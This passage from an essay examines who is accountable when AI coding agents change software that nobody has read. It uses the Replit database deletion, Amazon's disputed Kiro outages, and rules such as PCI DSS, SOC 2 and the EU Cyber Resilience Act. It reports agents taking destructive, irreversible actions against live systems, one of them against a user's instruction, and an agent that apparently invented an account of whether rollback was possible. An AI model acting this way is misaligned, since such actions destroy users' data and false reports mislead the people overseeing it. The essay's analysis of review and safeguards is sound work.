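Other parts of the story are less certain. The headline of The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) also says the tool faked data and told "fibs", but the article presents the story as Lemkin's claim. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin believed the agent had either invented its answer about the rollback or not known that one was possible. The agent's statement that it panicked doesn't establish why it deleted the data, because a language model can later produce a plausible explanation without any reliable record of what caused its earlier output.

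Reading the code would almost certainly not have prevented the deletion, because the agent ran a command against a live database and there was no pull request to review. A prompt asking Lemkin to approve the command might have stopped it, if Lemkin had read and understood the command. But users of Claude Code approve nearly all such prompts, and Lemkin was using a product designed for people who don't want to deal with code.

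As Masad's main remedy, Replit began separating the development database from the one with live data, so that an agent working on new code could not reach the live data. This protects the data even if nobody is watching the agent and it ignores an instruction like Lemkin's. Replit also promised better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### Amazon's outages and the disputed approval rule

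Amazon's case is less clear because the company disputes much of the reporting. On 20 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI tools had been involved in two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. Reuters' summary of the report describes a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

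In March, the newspaper's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that Amazon's shopping website and app had been down for nearly six hours, which the company blamed on an erroneous "software code deployment". Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for a meeting about recent outages listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a "trend of incidents". In the note, Dave Treadwell, the executive who later told staff not to use AI for its own sake, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

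Amazon published two rebuttals, one about AWS and one about the online shop.

| Subject | The Financial Times' account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption | A "brief" interruption to one cost-tracking service in one region, caused by misconfigured access |
| A second AWS outage | It also involved an AI tool | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |
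| The shop's outages, March 2026 | AI-assisted changes were a factor in a pattern of incidents | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Senior approval of AI-assisted changes | Treadwell announced it in the note | Amazon introduced no such requirement |

Both sides agree that the cost-tracking service failed in December and that an engineer had too much access. In its statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Some coverage claimed more than the evidence supports. Tech Brew (2026), for instance, wrote that Kiro "took down AWS for 13 hours", but Reuters quotes Amazon as saying that the outage affected a single service.

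Amazon blamed "user error" and, according to The Decoder, called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved. A person with the same access could have deleted the same environment, but the outage may have required both the engineer's excessive access and the agent's drastic choice, so Amazon's explanation doesn't rule out the Financial Times's. According to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees told the Financial Times that the engineers in both cases had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that the missing approval mattered.

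As with the Replit incident, reading source code would probably not have prevented the December incident. A colleague who saw the proposed action beforehand could have stopped it. Narrower permissions for the engineer could also have prevented it, because Kiro inherited them.

In the one shop incident that Amazon linked to an AI tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A reviewer could have caught this only by knowing that the advice was out of date. Outsiders can't judge from the words "software code deployment" whether a careful reader would have noticed the mistake behind the six-hour outage.

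Fortune (2026) adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing document, and that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon may have wanted to hide an embarrassing cause, or an editor may have corrected a draft that blamed AI without enough evidence.

The approval rule also remains in dispute. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Treadwell may have announced a measure that the company then dropped, or one that covered only a few teams. The public evidence doesn't establish that Amazon made senior engineers check AI's work, though articles often say it did.

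### What outside rules require

Companies that handle card payments must follow PCI DSS, a security standard that the card networks enforce through contracts. Version 4.0.1, published in June 2024, requires companies to review their custom software for vulnerabilities before release and fix any they find. The review can be manual, automated or both, so an AI reviewer could apparently do it.

If a company reviews code manually, the standard requires that the reviewer know secure programming and not be the code's author, and that management approve the result before release. These requirements don't apply if the company relies entirely on automated review. The standard doesn't specify who counts as the author when a developer asks an agent for code and then reviews it herself. The cautious interpretation is that she is the author, because otherwise she could meet the requirement for independent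 review by checking code she had requested.

Another part of PCI DSS would be harder for an AI reviewer to satisfy. For each change to a live system, the company has to document the reason, the effect on security, the test results and the approval of "authorized parties". An assessor will probably expect these parties to be people with roles in the company. But one person could approve many changes without reading the code, so the requirement guarantees only that somebody is responsible for them.

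Separation of duties comes from accounting, where the employee who requests a payment shouldn't also be able to approve it, since one dishonest person could then steal the money. In software, it means that nobody should be able to write a change and release it alone. Microsoft's managers wanted code review partly for this reason.

Business customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses its security controls. The criteria call for the company to authorise, test and approve changes, and to consider separation of duties when it grants access. They don't require a person to read every change. The auditor examines whether the company's controls are suitable and whether its staff follow them. If the written control requires a colleague's approval, having an AI reviewer approve the change instead breaches it. If the control allows AI to approve low-risk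 changes, the company has to persuade the auditor that this is good enough.

An AI reviewer separates duties only if the developer whose code it reviews can't control it. If she can edit its instructions, change the risk classifier or submit an approval through an agent, she can still release a change alone. A reviewer she can't alter gives better protection, even if it runs on the same model that wrote the code. A human colleague adds a further safeguard, because a dishonest developer would have to deceive or recruit that person.

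Records must also show these arrangements. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* uses the chain of recorded changes as the audit trail and puts approval gates on regulated or critical code. Such a trail works only if it distinguishes people from agents, and GitHub's records at Manji's startup did not do so.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in December 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix being available. The main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever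 is higher.

The Act mainly requires a manufacturer to assess its product's security risks, release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test and review its security regularly, and fix flaws without delay. It doesn't require a person to read the code, so an AI reviewer can do part of the work, but the manufacturer, which must be a person or an organisation, is responsible for the result. The Act probably wouldn't cover the shop's website alone, but it probably would cover an app that customers install on their phones.

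AI review could make a manufacturer's position worse if nobody acts on the findings. Models sometimes describe a defect and accept the change anyway, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did in 16 cases in one experiment. A company whose own logs accurately describe a security flaw would struggle to argue that it didn't know about it. The reporting deadlines are also easier to meet for companies whose staff understand their code, because a team must quickly establish which products and versions a flaw affects.

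### Who answers when nobody read the code?

Contracts and laws mostly hold the company responsible, and the company then decides who inside it is accountable. LeadDev's November 2026 survey covered the most difficult case, in which one agent produces a change, another checks it, and it is merged automatically. According to Kerner, 48% of respondents held the person who requested the change accountable for how it behaves in production, and 14% chose the person who approved it. The other 38% gave a different answer or none.

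Choosing the approver is odd, since a machine reviews and merges the code in this scenario, though respondents may have been thinking of a manager who approved the process. The requester is definitely a person, and she knows what she wanted, can test the result and could have asked a colleague to look at it. The Linux kernel's rule and the Claude Code team's motto, "You land it, you own it", also place responsibility on the requester.

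The kernel's rule is easier to defend because it also requires the person to review the code. That can become difficult at the pace Cherny described. He wrote that he had shipped 27 pull requests in one day, which would have left less than 18 minutes for each even if he had spent eight hours on nothing else. The avionics reviewers would read about 60 lines in that time.

People generally deserve blame only if they could have known about a problem and done something about it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system they barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A developer risks ending up in this position if her employer sets targets for AI use, counts the changes she merges and gives her no time to read them.

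A requester can be accountable for a failure without being to blame for it. Even if she did nothing wrong, a company can reasonably expect her to explain what she asked for, watch the release, and help repair the damage, because somebody has to and she is usually in the best position. It is unfair for the company to also punish her for missing something that its own process discouraged her from looking for.

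Blame for the missing check on the invoice page depends on the circumstances. If the developer never mentioned that customers may see only their own invoices, she shares the blame, because she could be expected to know that invoices are private. If an AI reviewer warned her about the missing check and she dismissed the warning, most of the blame is hers. But the manager who classified customer pages as low-risk made the worse mistake if the developer stated the rule, the tests passed, the AI reviewer found nothing, and company policy was not to spend time reading low-risk changes.

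Replit and Amazon handled this differently. Masad accepted that Replit's product should never have been able to delete the data, although Lemkin had chosen to run a live business on it. Amazon called both the AWS incident and the one in its shop "user error", but in the second case it also admitted that its systems had let the error do more damage than they should have. An engineer who follows bad advice may not be much to blame, and only the company can decide how far the resulting mistake may spread.

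Andrew Ambrosino, who works on Codex at OpenAI, told LeadDev that the responsibilities that remain uniquely human involve "context, accountability, and taste". An employer can make a developer accountable with one sentence in a policy, but she needs time to acquire context. If the employer doesn't want to pay for that time, it can still treat her fairly by stating in advance which changes she may release without reading and by accepting the blame if one of them fails.
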